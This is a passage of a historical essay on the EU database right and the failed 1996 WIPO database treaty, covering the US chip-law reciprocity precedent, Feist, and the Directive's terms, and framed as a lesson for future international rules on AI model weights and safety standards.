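# Failed intellectual property harmonization and international rules for AI: the database right, 1984 to 2026

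## How an intellectual property rule crosses borders

Intellectual property consists of legal rights over things that people can copy without taking them away from anyone, such as books, inventions, brand names and software. In March 1996 the European Union added a new one, the database right, which lets whoever invested in a database stop others from taking or reusing a substantial part of its contents. Lawyers call this kind of right *sui generis* ("of its own kind") because it covers what copyright and the other existing rights do not. The EU offered the right to foreign firms only if their home countries gave similar protection, and in the same year it proposed a treaty to extend the right worldwide. The United States government proposed its own version. Governments never adopted a treaty, and thirty years later most countries, including the United States, have no such right.

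The episode is a case of failed harmonization. Harmonization is the effort to make the laws of different countries the same, or close enough to work as one. It is again under discussion, this time for artificial intelligence. The question is what to expect, given the database record, from agreements on model weights, evaluations and safety standards. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and developers of open-weight models let anyone download it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Safety standards set out what developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, should do to limit the dangers, such as which tests to run or how to guard the weights.

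One well-documented failure can suggest what to look for in such negotiations, but it cannot establish a general pattern, because several possible causes were present at once. Schrader (1999) told the US Congress in *Intellectual Property Protection for Databases at the International Level* that American scientists, teachers and librarians opposed the new right, that the EU's condition for foreign firms was controversial, and that the 1996 conference had three weeks for three treaties. Comparison with other intellectual property negotiations, including some that succeeded, helps to separate these causes, though there are not many to compare.

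### Four routes

A copyright law has force only in the country that passed it. If a printer in Belgium copies a French novel, the novelist needs a right under Belgian law, and Belgium decides whether foreigners get one. In the mid-nineteenth century, European states dealt with this by signing bilateral agreements. In *International Protection of Copyright and Related Rights*, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that hosts intellectual property treaties, describes the resulting patchwork as neither consistent nor comprehensive. The states responded with the Berne Convention of 1886, which is still the main copyright treaty.

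A treaty of this kind is the most obvious way for a rule to cross borders. States agree on a common text, and each then puts it into its own law.

Reciprocity needs no common text. One country legislates alone and offers the benefit to foreigners whose governments do likewise.

An intellectual property rule can cross borders as part of a trade agreement. A government that cares little about foreign patents or copyrights may agree to protect them because it wants to sell its textiles or grain abroad. The main example is TRIPS, the 1994 agreement that made minimum intellectual property standards a condition of membership in the World Trade Organization.

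Under mutual recognition, countries keep their different rules but accept each other's tests, certificates or approvals. A telephone that passed its safety tests in one country can then be sold in the other without being tested again. This works where there is a certificate to accept, but it does less for a property right, which bars other people from doing certain things and so has to be part of the law wherever they might do them.

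### What foreigners get

Under national treatment, a country gives foreigners the same protection as its own nationals, whatever their home law offers. Under reciprocity, it protects foreigners only if their home country gives comparable protection in return, which puts more pressure on foreign governments to adopt similar laws.

Suppose country A creates a fifteen-year right over some product and country B has no such right. If A applies national treatment, B's firms get fifteen years of protection in A, while people in B can still copy A's products for free. Passing a similar law would gain B's exporters nothing and would take cheap copies away from B's public. If A insists on reciprocity, B's firms have no protection in A until B legislates, which gives them a reason to lobby for a law at home. The strength of that reason depends on how much they sell in A and whether they want such a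 right at all, and people in B who make a living from the copies will lobby against the law. If A's law treats a local subsidiary as a local firm, B's firms can instead get protection by opening a subsidiary in A, which may be cheaper than lobbying.

Under national treatment alone, a country can benefit from doing nothing. The Berne Convention therefore ties national treatment to membership and requires every member to grant minimum rights, including a copyright term of at least the author's life plus fifty years for most works. A government that wants automatic protection for its authors in all the member countries has to join and grant those rights. WIPO also counts it as an advantage that, once a country joins, foreign books can no longer circulate there without permission at lower prices than local authors' books.

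Even so, the United States stayed out until March 1, 1989, more than a century after the signing. One reason it could do so is that American works could still get protection under the convention. Article 3 of the current text, in WIPO's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, protects a work by an author from a nonmember country if it is first published in a member country, or is published there within thirty days of its first publication elsewhere. An American novel published in Toronto within thirty days of its publication in New York qualified.

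The Berne Convention largely forbids reciprocity among its members. Article 5 makes an author's rights abroad "independent of the existence of protection in the country of origin". The original 1886 text, signed by ten countries, was more restrictive. In WIPO's copy, foreign authors receive the rights of "natives" only if they have completed the formalities of their home country, and for no longer than protection lasts there. Some reciprocity is still allowed. According to WIPO's *Summary of the Berne Convention*, a member may stop protecting a foreign work when its copyright expires in its country of origin. Similar limits apply to industrial designs and to the artist's share in resales of a painting, and members may retaliate against an outside country that fails to protect their authors adequately.

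The ban on reciprocity covers copyright, so a government that creates a right outside copyright can attach any condition it likes. That is how the EU's 1996 Database Directive could require reciprocity for the database right but, as Schrader points out, not for the copyright rules in the same law. The choice between national treatment and reciprocity is still contentious. In May 2026 WIPO's copyright committee listed both among the points it had to discuss further before it could agree to hold a conference on broadcasters' rights.

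### From committee to statute book

A WIPO treaty usually begins in a committee of experts. WIPO's *Decision-Making Bodies* describes how the General Assembly of member states sets up a standing committee to work out, among other things, whether a new treaty is needed. Governments submit proposals there and argue over drafts. When the committee has made enough progress, the Assembly can convene a diplomatic conference, a high-level meeting held solely to finish the text.

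That last step can be quick. According to a WIPO (1996) conference paper, a preparatory committee met on May 20 and 21, 1996, to consider the agenda for the December conference at which the database treaty would come up. The Assembly, which met on May 21 and 22, approved the committee's conclusions. The last step can also take decades. According to WIPO's 2026 progress report to the Assembly, the broadcasting treaty has been on the agenda of every session of the copyright committee since 1998. The end seemed close when WIPO's *General Assembly Approves Convening of Diplomatic Conference* (2006) announced a conference for November 19 to December 7, 2007, but the conference never took place. After the committee's session in May 2026, *WIPO* (2026), from the advocacy group Third World Network, described "continued deadlock", while Wolters Kluwer's *WIPO SCCR Breakthroughs on Copyright L&Es and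 Broadcast* reported significant procedural headway. Both descriptions fit a treaty still in draft after 28 years. Treaties that fail in committee tend to stall like this without being voted down.

If a conference does meet, it starts from a draft that WIPO calls the Basic Proposal. WIPO explained the procedure in 2024, when some 1,200 delegates and observers gathered to settle a treaty on genetic resources. One main committee negotiates the substance, and another handles the administrative and final clauses, such as who may join and how many members the treaty needs before it takes effect. The full conference then adopts the text. According to WIPO's glossary of treaty terms, adoption under international law requires two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

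A conference may adopt nothing, or postpone a text to a later meeting, as the 1996 conference did with the database treaty. A treaty may still follow years later. Managing IP's *WIPO Audiovisual Treaty* reports that negotiators abandoned talks on the rights of film and television performers twelve years before a conference in Beijing produced a treaty in 2012.

Signature comes next, but it does not yet bind a government to the treaty's terms. IP-Watch's *WIPO Lauded For New Beijing Treaty On Audiovisual Performances* (2012) reports that 156 WIPO members attended the Beijing conference. Of these, 122 signed the final act, which only records that the conference took place and what it adopted, and 48 signed the treaty itself. Signing a treaty mainly obliges a government to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The Beijing treaty would enter into force three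 months after its thirtieth ratification.

Ratification is the act by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty. The period between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires, and it may have to win support for each separately. For the WIPO Copyright Treaty, one of the two treaties that the 1996 conference did adopt, the US Senate consented to ratification in October 1998, and Congress also passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to bring American law into line with the treaty.

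A treaty to protect the layouts of computer chips, adopted at a conference in Washington in 1989, has also stalled for decades. WIPO's *IPIC Notification No. 1* lists Ghana, Liberia, Zambia, Guatemala, Egypt and China among the signatories, but of those six only Egypt has ratified. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Saint Lucia have also joined, and according to WIPO's *Washington Treaty on Intellectual Property in Respect of Integrated Circuits* the treaty has still not entered into force. The number of ratifications understates the rule's reach, however, because many countries protect chip layouts as members of the World Trade Organization. The UK government's *Washington Treaty* (2016), a response to a freedom-of-information request, gives no plans to join and notes that WTO membership already obliges Britain to provide the protection.

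Domestic law is the last stage, but it affects the earlier ones. A delegation that expects its own legislature to reject a text has little reason to push for it in Geneva, so opposition at home can stop a treaty long before any parliament sees it. Governments that want to avoid all these stages can issue a declaration instead, and they often do so because it creates no binding obligation.

### Facts, and the sweat of the brow

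Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts. Nobody is the author of a town's population or a train's departure time, and if the first person to publish such a fact could own it, everyone who repeated it would need permission. The Berne Convention accordingly does not protect news of the day or mere items of press information. It does protect collections such as encyclopaedias and anthologies, where the selection and arrangement of the contents amount to an intellectual creation. That protection covers only the selection and arrangement, so a reader may still copy individual facts.

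Some courts gave more protection to people who compiled plain lists. Under the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, also known as industrious effort, compilers earned copyright through the labour and money they spent collecting information, even if the result showed no creativity. In the standard example, a rival could publish the same names and numbers as an existing telephone directory but had to collect them independently. Britain and Ireland applied this standard to databases in general, the Netherlands applied a similar one to directories, and some federal appeals courts in the United States followed it too.

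The Supreme Court ended the American version in 1991, in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*. Feist, a directory publisher, had copied listings from a telephone company's white pages. The Court held that an alphabetical list of subscribers lacked the originality that copyright requires, however much work went into it.

Electronic databases are hard to protect under a copyright test that requires creativity. Schrader explains that a computerized database tends to be comprehensive, and a compiler who includes everything has arguably selected nothing. The arrangement may not count either, since it often comes from search software supplied by an outside vendor. A producer could therefore spend heavily on a complete and accurate collection and have a weaker claim to copyright than the editor of a short anthology. After *Feist*, American database producers began to ask for a new kind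 of protection based on investment, which the European Commission was already developing.

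## 1984 to 1996: From chip designs to the European database right

The United States attached a reciprocity condition to a new intellectual property right in computer chip designs twelve years before the European Union did so for databases. Manufacturers build up a chip in layers, and in the early 1980s they set the pattern of each layer with a stencil called a mask. Designing the patterns took a great deal of skilled work, but a copyist could in principle strip a finished chip layer by layer, photograph it and make new masks from the photographs. American firms believed that Japanese competitors were doing this, and neither patents nor copyright clearly prevented it.

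Correa (1989), in *Integrated Circuits*, a study for the UN's industrial development agency, describes a five-year debate that the American chip industry started and that divided Congress. The Senate's judiciary committee wanted to extend copyright to chips, since courts already knew how to apply it. The House committee objected that chips are purely functional and that copyright excludes purely functional things. Publishers opposed a copyright exception that would let engineers copy a rival's chip to study it. Chipmakers opposed protecting designs from countries that gave American ones no real protection. Copyright would have required this because the United States belonged to the Universal Copyright Convention, which obliges its members to give each other's works national treatment.

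Congress avoided both problems by creating a separate right. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of November 1984 gives the owner of a chip layout, or "mask work", ten years of protection if the owner registers it within two years of first selling the chip. Competitors may still take the chip apart, copy the layout for analysis and use what they learn in an original layout of their own. Because the new right was not copyright, Congress could decide for itself which foreigners would have it.

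### The chip law's offer to foreigners

Section 902 of the U.S. Code, *Subject matter of protection*, protects foreign owners whose country has joined the United States in a treaty on chip layouts, and any layout that first goes on sale in the United States, whoever owns it. Most other foreign owners depend on the president, who may extend protection to a country by proclamation after finding that it protects American owners on substantially the same basis as it protects its own nationals, or as the Act provides.

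Read literally, that wording might let a country with a weak law qualify, as long as the law treated Americans and locals alike, but foreign governments did not expect such a generous reading. Correa quotes the legal scholar Thomas Dreier, who concluded from the legislative history that a country would not qualify by claiming that its copyright or unfair competition law already covered chips.

Foreign legislatures needed time to act, so section 914, the U.S. Code's *International transitional provisions* (2000), let the secretary of commerce protect a country's chipmakers in the meantime. The secretary had to find that the country was making "good faith efforts and reasonable progress" toward a treaty or a law, and that its nationals were not copying chips without permission. The secretary could end the protection if either condition lapsed, so a government that stopped work on a law risked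 losing it. Congress gave the secretary this power for three years and extended it twice, to July 1995.

By the end of October 1985, according to Correa, the American authorities had petitions on behalf of fourteen countries, which together made nearly all the chips produced outside the United States. As late as September 1988 no president had issued a proclamation, so the United States was still relying on interim orders. Japan passed a chip law in May 1985, six months after the American one. Sweden and the European Community followed in December 1986, and by 1989 Britain, West Germany, France, the Netherlands, Denmark, Spain, Austria, Australia and Italy had chip laws too. All of them chose a ten-year term.

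Congress credited section 914 with this in 1987 and again in 1991. A legislature's praise for its own statute is weak evidence, but Correa, who doubted that the Act did much good, also called its reciprocity clause a major reason for the speed of adoption. Britain, the Netherlands and Australia had no obvious need for a new law, because the accepted view there had been that copyright covered chip layouts. All three passed special laws anyway, which supports the same explanation.

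The condition put the most pressure on countries that had chip sales to lose. Japanese firms were gaining on American ones and wanted protection in the American market. They obtained 1,040 of the 3,003 registrations that the US Copyright Office made up to September 1987. Japan gave up little by passing a chip law at home, since its own manufacturers would use it too. No developing country had passed such a law by 1989, not even South Korea, which was just entering the industry.

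Other countries adopted the rule before anyone knew whether it helped. The American share of the world chip market fell from about 60 percent in 1984 to 42 percent in 1988, which Correa attributes to better and cheaper Japanese manufacturing. Chip piracy turned out to be rare. To copy a dense chip exactly, a pirate also had to reproduce the original maker's secret fabrication process, and some of the cases that witnesses described to Congress were legitimate reverse engineering. By 1989 only one dispute had reached the courts, a case between two American companies that Brooktree eventually won against Advanced Micro Devices.

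### Why the United States and Japan rejected the chip treaty

WIPO began drafting a treaty on chip layouts in 1985. The United States welcomed this and offered to host the final conference in Washington. WIPO's *Industrial Property* (1989), in its official note on the conference, lists 72 participating states and records that Ralph Oman, the head of the American delegation, was unanimously elected president. The conference ran from May 8 to 26, 1989, and adopted the treaty by 49 votes to two, with five abstentions. The two votes against came from the United States and Japan, which together made about 90 percent of the world's chips.

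Correa identifies two main disagreements. One was over compulsory licences, which let someone use protected material without the owner's consent in return for payment. WIPO's *Treaty on Intellectual Property in Respect of Integrated Circuits* (1989) allows them in Article 6(3), "in circumstances that are not ordinary", if the applicant has tried and failed to get permission commercially and the authorities consider the licence necessary for a vital national purpose. Each government decides which purposes are vital. The American delegation had proposed allowing them only for declared health or safety emergencies, proven breaches of competition law, and the government's own use. Some observers thought the Americans were worried less about chips than about the precedent for drug patents.

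The other disagreement concerned goods containing copied chips, such as a car with a copied chip in its digital clock. American and Japanese law covered such goods explicitly. Developing countries, which imported the chips and most of the goods, feared that a rights holder could have customs officers stop a whole shipment over one cheap component. Under the compromise, Article 3 preserves the owner's right when a chip is inside another product, but Article 6, which lists what states must prohibit, mentions only layouts and chips.

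The treaty was weaker than American law on several other points. It requires eight years of protection instead of ten. Under the American Act, a buyer who unknowingly acquires copied chips must pay a reasonable royalty on those it sells after learning they were copied, while the treaty lets states excuse such a buyer altogether. According to the notes in WIPO's published edition of the text, the United States also proposed that members could suspend the treaty toward a country that ignored a ruling. In the version the conference adopted, disputes end in a recommendation.

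Article 13 forbids reservations, so the United States could not have joined the treaty while opting out of the parts it disliked. Joining would also have taken away leverage that had worked well, because section 902 would have immediately extended American protection to nationals of every member country, including those whose governments had done only the minimum the treaty required.

According to WIPO's list of signatories, no member of the European Community signed the treaty, although the Community had supported the text. The treaty still has three of the five ratifications or accessions it needs to take effect.

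The United States and Japan, the two leading chip producers, lost the vote at WIPO in 1989, but they had already put chip layouts on the agenda of the world trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets. TRIPS, which came out of those talks in 1994, gave them nearly all they wanted. It keeps most of the Washington text but leaves out Article 6(3). It allows compulsory licences for chip technology only for noncommercial public use or to correct anticompetitive conduct, which is close to what the American delegation had asked for in 1989. It also covers goods that contain copied chips, requires innocent buyers to pay the royalty and sets a minimum term of ten years.

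### From consultation to proposal, 1988 to 1992

At an early WIPO session on chips, a West German delegate warned against "creating separate systems of sui generis protection for all new technologies". Databases became the next candidate for such protection in June 1988, when the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, published a consultation document called *Copyright and the Challenge of Technology*. The document also covered piracy, home taping and computer programs. In it, the Commission asked whether a compilation of unprotected material needed copyright or a right of its own. At a hearing in 1990, most of the interested organizations preferred copyright.

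Copyright, however, was becoming less useful to compilers. The Dutch dictionary publisher Van Dale sued a man who had put its list of some 230,000 headwords on a computer. In January 1991 the Dutch Supreme Court held that such a list has no copyright unless the selection expresses the author's personal view. The US decision in *Feist* came two months later. Rural Telephone, a small Kansas company, had refused to license its listings to Feist, which was compiling a directory for a wider area and had licences from the ten other telephone companies there. Feist used Rural's listings anyway. Rural lost, although there was no doubt that Feist had copied. Of the 46,878 entries in Feist's book, 1,309 matched Rural's, including four that Rural had invented to catch copyists.

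The Supreme Court also based its decision on the Constitution. McManis (2001), in *Database Protection in the Digital Information Age*, suggests that the Court meant to prevent Congress from reversing the result. Congress could not simply amend the Copyright Act to reward hard work, but would have to create another kind of protection under a different power. Lower courts soon applied the ruling to commercial products. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed the wholesale copying of a comprehensive listing of cable television systems because the compiler had left nothing out.

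Other countries were settling on the same test. TRIPS protects compilations whose selection or arrangement makes them "intellectual creations", and a Canadian court cited *Feist* as a useful guide when it denied copyright to the contents of a yellow pages directory. The Commission wanted one copyright standard for all member states and chose the stricter one, under which a database must be its author's own intellectual creation. British and Irish publishers would then lose the protection their courts had given to plain lists, but a separate right could make up for the loss.

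In 1992 the European Commission proposed giving database makers a ten-year right against "unfair extraction", which covered only copying for commercial purposes. If a published database was the only possible source of its contents, the maker would have had to license them on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. McManis distinguishes laws that punish the copyist of data for behaving unfairly from laws that give the collector a property right. The proposal was close to the first approach, which the US Supreme Court had used in 1918 in *International News Service v. Associated Press*, when it stopped a news agency from taking a rival's reports and selling them in competition with it.

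### How unfair extraction became a property right

Three of these limits disappeared over the next four years. It is easier to tell which institution removed each one than which companies had asked for it. The European Parliament called for a fifteen-year term in 1993, and the Commission adopted it in a revised draft that autumn. The Council, where the member governments sit, made the other two changes. Its July 1995 text extended the right to copying for any purpose and deleted the compulsory licences, which publishers had opposed.

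The governments had reason to think they could do without the licences. Three months earlier, in *Magill*, the European Court of Justice had ruled that British and Irish broadcasters broke competition law by refusing to let a magazine print their weekly programme listings. A court could therefore force a database owner to license its data in an extreme case. But the newcomer would have to bring a long and costly case and prove that the owner dominated a market, whereas under the 1992 draft it would only have had to show that the data was available nowhere else. The final law keeps a trace of the old provision in Article 16(3), which, as McManis notes, required the Commission to report by the end of 2001, and every three years after that, on whether the right was harming competition enough to justify compulsory licences.

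The move from unfairness to property also made the reciprocity condition easier to defend legally. The Paris Convention, the main treaty on patents and trademarks, requires national treatment in unfair competition law too. An American firm could have argued that a rule against unfair extraction was part of that law and that Europe had to apply it to Americans. That argument is much harder to make about a new kind of property that no treaty mentions.

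Parliament and the Council adopted Directive 96/9/EC on March 11, 1996, and member states had to write it into their own legislation by January 1, 1998. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for it, describe "a very great imbalance in the level of investment in the database sector", both between member states and between Europe and the world's largest database-producing countries. McManis reads that last phrase as a veiled reference to the United States. In 1997, a witness for American intellectual property lawyers told Congress that the United States produced 64.2 percent of the world's databases and that only nine other countries produced more than a hundred each.

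The Commission inferred that stronger rights would bring more investment. Its own comparison gave some reason to doubt this, because the American industry had stayed ahead after *Feist* took away much of its copyright protection. American producers also had one language, a large home market and free use of federal government data, since US law gives the government no copyright in its own works. If those advantages explained the lead, a new right would do little to close the gap. Economists could not test the inference until the right had been in force for some years. The choice of reciprocity fits the Commission's aim of helping European firms catch up with American ones, because American firms would have gained the most at first from national treatment.

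### What the right covers

Suppose a company collects the prices of used tractors from auctions across Europe, checks them and sells access to the results. The Directive defines a database as a collection of independent items, on paper or in a computer, that are arranged systematically and individually accessible. The price collection qualifies, since a customer can look up a single sale.

The maker must then show "substantial investment" in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Money, time and effort all count, and there is no minimum sum. Unlike copyright, the right does not require creativity. The Directive defines the maker as whoever takes the initiative and the risk of investing, so a contractor who types in the data for a fee has no claim. Protection begins when the database is complete and, unlike protection under the American chip law, requires no registration.

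The right lets the maker forbid extraction and re-utilization. Extraction is the transfer of all or a substantial part of the contents to another medium, even temporarily. Re-utilization is making all or a substantial part available to the public, whether on paper, by rental or online. A rival that downloads the whole price file has extracted it, and if it then puts the prices on its own website, it has also re-utilized them.

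Whether a part is substantial may depend on its quantity or its quality. Two thousand prices out of a hundred thousand might not be many, but a court could find them substantial if they are the only recent ones and the hardest to collect. A lawful user may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, and a contract term that says otherwise is void. But nobody may take insubstantial parts repeatedly and systematically in a way that conflicts with the normal exploitation of the database. Otherwise a rival could take a hundred prices a day and have the whole file in less than three years.

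The Directive does not make anyone the owner of a fact, so a competitor may go to the same auctions and write down the same prices. That freedom is useful only when others can collect the facts themselves, which they cannot do with the records of a single stock exchange or measurements of a storm that has passed. The compulsory licences of 1992 were meant for these cases.

Protection lasts for fifteen years from the January 1 after the maker completes the database. If the maker publishes it within that time, a new fifteen-year period starts on the January 1 after publication, so a database completed in 2000 and published in 2003 is protected until the end of 2018. A substantial change to the contents gives the resulting database its own fifteen years if the change amounts to a substantial new investment. Many small additions and corrections can add up to such a change, and thorough checking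 may count too. The tractor company updates its prices every week, so its current database may never lose protection if the company keeps spending enough. The Directive leaves unclear whether an old price in the current file loses protection after fifteen years or shares in the new term.

Each member state may adopt three exceptions to the right. The first lets a lawful user extract a substantial part of a paper database for private purposes. The second lets a lawful user extract a substantial part of any database for noncommercial teaching or research, as long as the source is named. The third lets the state use databases for public security and for administrative or court proceedings. The teaching and research exception covers extraction only, so an agricultural economist could copy the tractor prices to study them but could not publish a substantial part of the data for others to check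 the results. The 1996 text has no exception for news reporting.

### Who has the right

Article 11 gives the right to makers and rightholders who are nationals of a member state or live in the EU. It also covers companies formed under the law of a member state that have their registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the EU. If a company has only its registered office there, its operations must have a genuine, continuing link to a member state's economy. Everyone else gets the right only through an agreement that the Council concludes on a proposal from the Commission. Under Recital 56, foreign makers have the right "only if such third countries offer comparable protection" to European databases.

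Suppose three publishers each have their own database of tractor prices, and a competitor in Lyon copies all three databases in full and sells the prices online.

The publisher in Ohio has no claim under the database right. It is not a European company and has no office in the EU, American law offers nothing comparable, and the Council has made no agreement with the United States. The Berne Convention gives it copyright in France, but copyright does not cover the prices themselves. The publisher may be able to sue the Lyon firm for breach of contract if the firm was a subscriber, but probably not if it got the file from somebody else.

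The same publisher could set up a Dublin subsidiary under Irish law, with staff who collect prices and sell subscriptions. If the subsidiary initiates and pays for the database, it is the maker and has the right in every member state, even though its shares are American-owned. A letterbox company in Dublin would fail the genuine-link test. A branch office would not qualify either, because it is legally part of the Ohio company.

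The case is less clear if the parent builds the database in Ohio and transfers it to the subsidiary. Article 11 mentions rightholders as well as makers, which suggests that a transfer might be enough. But recital 56 refers only to makers, and the parent has no European right to transfer. A careful lawyer would have the Dublin company commission and finance the work from the start.

The publisher in Paris has the right automatically and can sue anywhere in the EU, but it has no such right in the United States. Under *Feist*, an Ohio competitor may copy the prices from the Paris database and sell them to American farmers, though it would infringe if it sold them in France.

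Both the Ohio and the Paris publisher would therefore gain from an American law. Large American firms with working European subsidiaries had less reason to ask for one, because they could use the Dublin route. Smaller firms that sold to Europe from the United States had the most to lose.

The European offer was in some ways less inviting than the American one of 1984. The chip law offered interim protection to countries that were making progress, even before their legislatures had voted. The Directive offered nothing until the Council had concluded an agreement, and it did not define "comparable" protection. Still, the United States could hardly object to the principle. McManis considers this exactly the tactic that Congress had used for chips.

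### Early criticism

The most influential early critique was *Intellectual Property Rights in Data?* (1997), by the American law professors J. H. Reichman and Pamela Samuelson. They accepted that too few people will invest in collecting data if anyone may copy it at once. Collecting data is expensive and copying it is cheap. The time rivals needed to catch up once gave the first producer a chance to recover its costs, but that time shrinks to almost nothing when the product is a digital file.

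Reichman and Samuelson objected to the remedy. Patent and copyright law require owners to give something in return for exclusivity. An inventor has to disclose an invention that is new and not obvious, and an author gets control over an expression while the facts and ideas stay free. The database right requires only spending, and Reichman and Samuelson argued that it in effect protects the data itself. They feared that a database might never enter the public domain if its owner kept it up to date, because the term was renewable. They also thought the right would let established producers keep out newcomers who wanted to combine existing data into new products, and would raise costs for scientists, who routinely reuse one another's measurements.

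Defenders of the Directive could answer that anyone may collect the same facts again and use insubstantial parts of a database freely. This answer works well for tractor prices but poorly for data with a single source, where the Council had removed compulsory licences and left newcomers with only competition law. The concern about renewal also rests on the wording of the law. In 1997, however, the predictions about newcomers and science were no better tested than the Commission's prediction of more investment, because no member state had yet had time to observe the right at work.

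Reichman and Samuelson proposed two alternatives. One was an unfair competition law that would prohibit only copying that threatened the original producer's market. The other would let the producer block copying for a short time, after which anyone could use the data to make a new product by paying a reasonable fee. Like the Commission's 1992 draft, both would have protected the investment without giving the investor full control over who could use the data.

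## 1996: The database treaty at Geneva

The European Union took its database right to WIPO before it had finished enacting it. WIPO's committees of experts had been working since 1991 to update the Berne Convention, and later also on an agreement for performers and record producers. In the memorandum that opens WIPO's *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Intellectual Property* (1996), the committees' chairman, Jukka Liedes of Finland, describes how databases were added to this agenda. The European Commission first described its plans in December 1994, and a discussion paper followed in September 1995. In February 1996, a month before the Directive passed, the EU and its member states submitted draft articles for a treaty. Several delegations were interested but wanted more study and clearer concepts.

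The United States submitted its own draft in May, and a matching bill, H.R. 3531, reached the House of Representatives the same month. The bill followed the Directive on most points but gave database makers 25 years of protection instead of 15. It targeted copying that caused or threatened competitive harm, not noncompetitive uses. The bill's backers cited *Feist* as justification, and the Directive's reciprocity condition, adopted two months earlier, gave American producers another reason to want it.

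Delegations disagreed in May on whether databases were ready for a conference. WIPO's member states still called one for December 2 to 20, without settling how many treaties it should adopt. The director general's note on the plans listed databases last, after the word "perhaps". Liedes was left to decide how many treaties to draft, and on August 30 he published three drafts: one on copyright, one on performers and record producers, and one on databases. He reasoned that a single text would oblige every government to examine and implement all of it. Separate texts also allowed the conference to drop databases without endangering the other two.

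### What the draft required

Most of the thirteen articles in the database draft resemble the Directive, and every country that joined would have had to create much the same right. But the draft was stricter in several ways. It defined a substantial part as any portion that mattered to the value of the database, including many small portions added together. According to Liedes's notes, a court could ask whether a new product made from that portion might replace the original in the market. If a magazine copied only the prices of one popular model from the tractor company's price file into a buyer's guide, and the guide drew customers away from the full file, even that small share might count as substantial.

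The draft left out the Directive's guarantee that lawful users may take insubstantial parts. It allowed exceptions, such as for research or teaching, but did not require any. Any exception had to be limited to special cases, leave the normal exploitation of the database intact and not unreasonably harm the maker's interests. According to Liedes's notes, a country could also refuse to allow any private copying from electronic databases. The right covered even reuse that earned no money, whereas the American bill was limited to competitive harm. Article 10, which grew out of an American proposal, would have banned devices and services for defeating copy protection.

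Liedes left the length of protection to the conference. Article 8 offered a choice between the American term of at least 25 years and the European term of at least 15. Liedes observed in the notes that a short term could be enough for a constantly updated database, because old versions soon lose their value, whereas an encyclopaedia or a set of maps might need longer to earn back its cost. Liedes still advised a single term for practical reasons. As in the Directive, substantial new investment would renew the term.

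Under Article 7, a maker from any member country would have had, in every other member country, both the rights that country gave its own nationals and the rights in the treaty. Liedes modelled this on the Berne Convention and called it "global and unlimited national treatment". This rule would have replaced the Directive's reciprocity condition for all countries that joined.

### What each side stood to gain

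The EU would have given up little by accepting Article 7. Every treaty member would have had to pass a law comparable to the Directive, as the reciprocity condition required, and makers from countries outside the treaty would still have had no claim to the European right. In return, European makers would have gained protection in the United States and any other country that joined.

The choice of term mattered more. If the conference had chosen 25 years, the EU would have had to lengthen its own term before most member states had written the right into their laws. If it had chosen 15 years and Congress had enacted 25, European makers would have had 25 years of protection in the United States, while American makers would have had 15 in Europe. The draft had no equivalent of the Berne Convention's exception, which lets a country stop protecting a foreign work once its protection has ended at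 home.

American producers, the world's largest makers of databases, had the most to gain from the treaty. It would have given them the European right without requiring them to set up European subsidiaries, and it would have obliged Congress to give them at home the protection that *Feist* had denied them.

Once in force in both the United States and the EU, the treaty would have let the Ohio publisher of tractor prices sue its Lyon competitor in France under the database right, without needing a Dublin company. Article 11 of the draft extended protection to existing databases for whatever remained of their term, so the publisher's current file would have qualified. The publisher could also have stopped a rival in Ohio from copying the file. In exchange, it would have lost its freedom to copy the Paris publisher's prices and sell them to American farmers.

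Large American firms that already had working subsidiaries in Europe would have gained mainly in the United States. American users of data, and countries that produced few databases and imported most of theirs, would have borne much of the cost. The draft had no compulsory licences to reduce that cost, although it left each country's competition law intact.

### Opposition in the United States

Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents and trademarks, headed the American delegation. He had been the main author of the Clinton administration's 1995 plan for copyright on the internet, and bills based on that plan stalled in Congress. In an interview published in June 1996, which the law professor Peter Jaszi quotes in *Summary of International Copyright and IP Activities*, Lehman was asked what would happen if the bills failed. He said that the government would go to Geneva and try to negotiate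 treaties. Congress might then have to pass laws to implement them, which would give the administration "a sort of second bite of the apple".

Lehman was talking about the copyright bills, but the database proposal took the same route. H.R. 3531 never had a hearing, so nobody had bargained with scientists or librarians over exceptions before the United States presented its text abroad. Jaszi warned before the conference that groups that had opposed the copyright bills might try to stop an agreement in Geneva, then prevent ratification, and finally block the implementing laws.

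The Patent and Trademark Office asked for public comments only after Liedes had published the draft. In November the American Association of Law Libraries' *Resolution on the SUI Generis Protection of Databases* (1996) opposed any such right, whether by treaty or by statute. The librarians objected that a maker could renew the 25-year term repeatedly. They pointed out that copyright law allows fair use and some copying by libraries, while the database proposal had no equivalent, so a plain list would be better protected than a novel. They also worried about court decisions, statutes and other public records. The draft let each country decide how to treat databases made by its own government, but a private company that compiled government records would have had the same right as any other maker.

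The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, sent its comments on November 22, ten days before the conference opened. According to EFF's *WIPO Archive*, it asked the government to take the database treaty off the agenda and called the treaty route an "end run" around Congress. Some of its objections overstated the draft. For instance, it claimed that a minor change to a database would restart the term of protection, but Article 8 required a substantial new investment. Its complaint that H.R. 3531 contained no fair use rights was more serious, because the treaty left exceptions to national law and that bill was the proposed US law. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press also objected, telling the delegation that the new right would impede reporting, teaching and science.

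Robert Schrieffer, the president of the American Physical Society, wrote to the secretary of commerce, Mickey Kantor, asking the government to defer the negotiations until there had been a public discussion of how the treaty would affect science. According to *Digital Agenda* (Park 1996), a newsletter item hostile to the treaty, Lehman replied that it was important "that the international treaty process not be derailed or delayed" and that delay would "frustrate the Nation's interests".

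The reply was a refusal, but it defended the treaty process in general and made no specific argument for the database draft. The delegation held the same position at the conference.

### Three weeks in December

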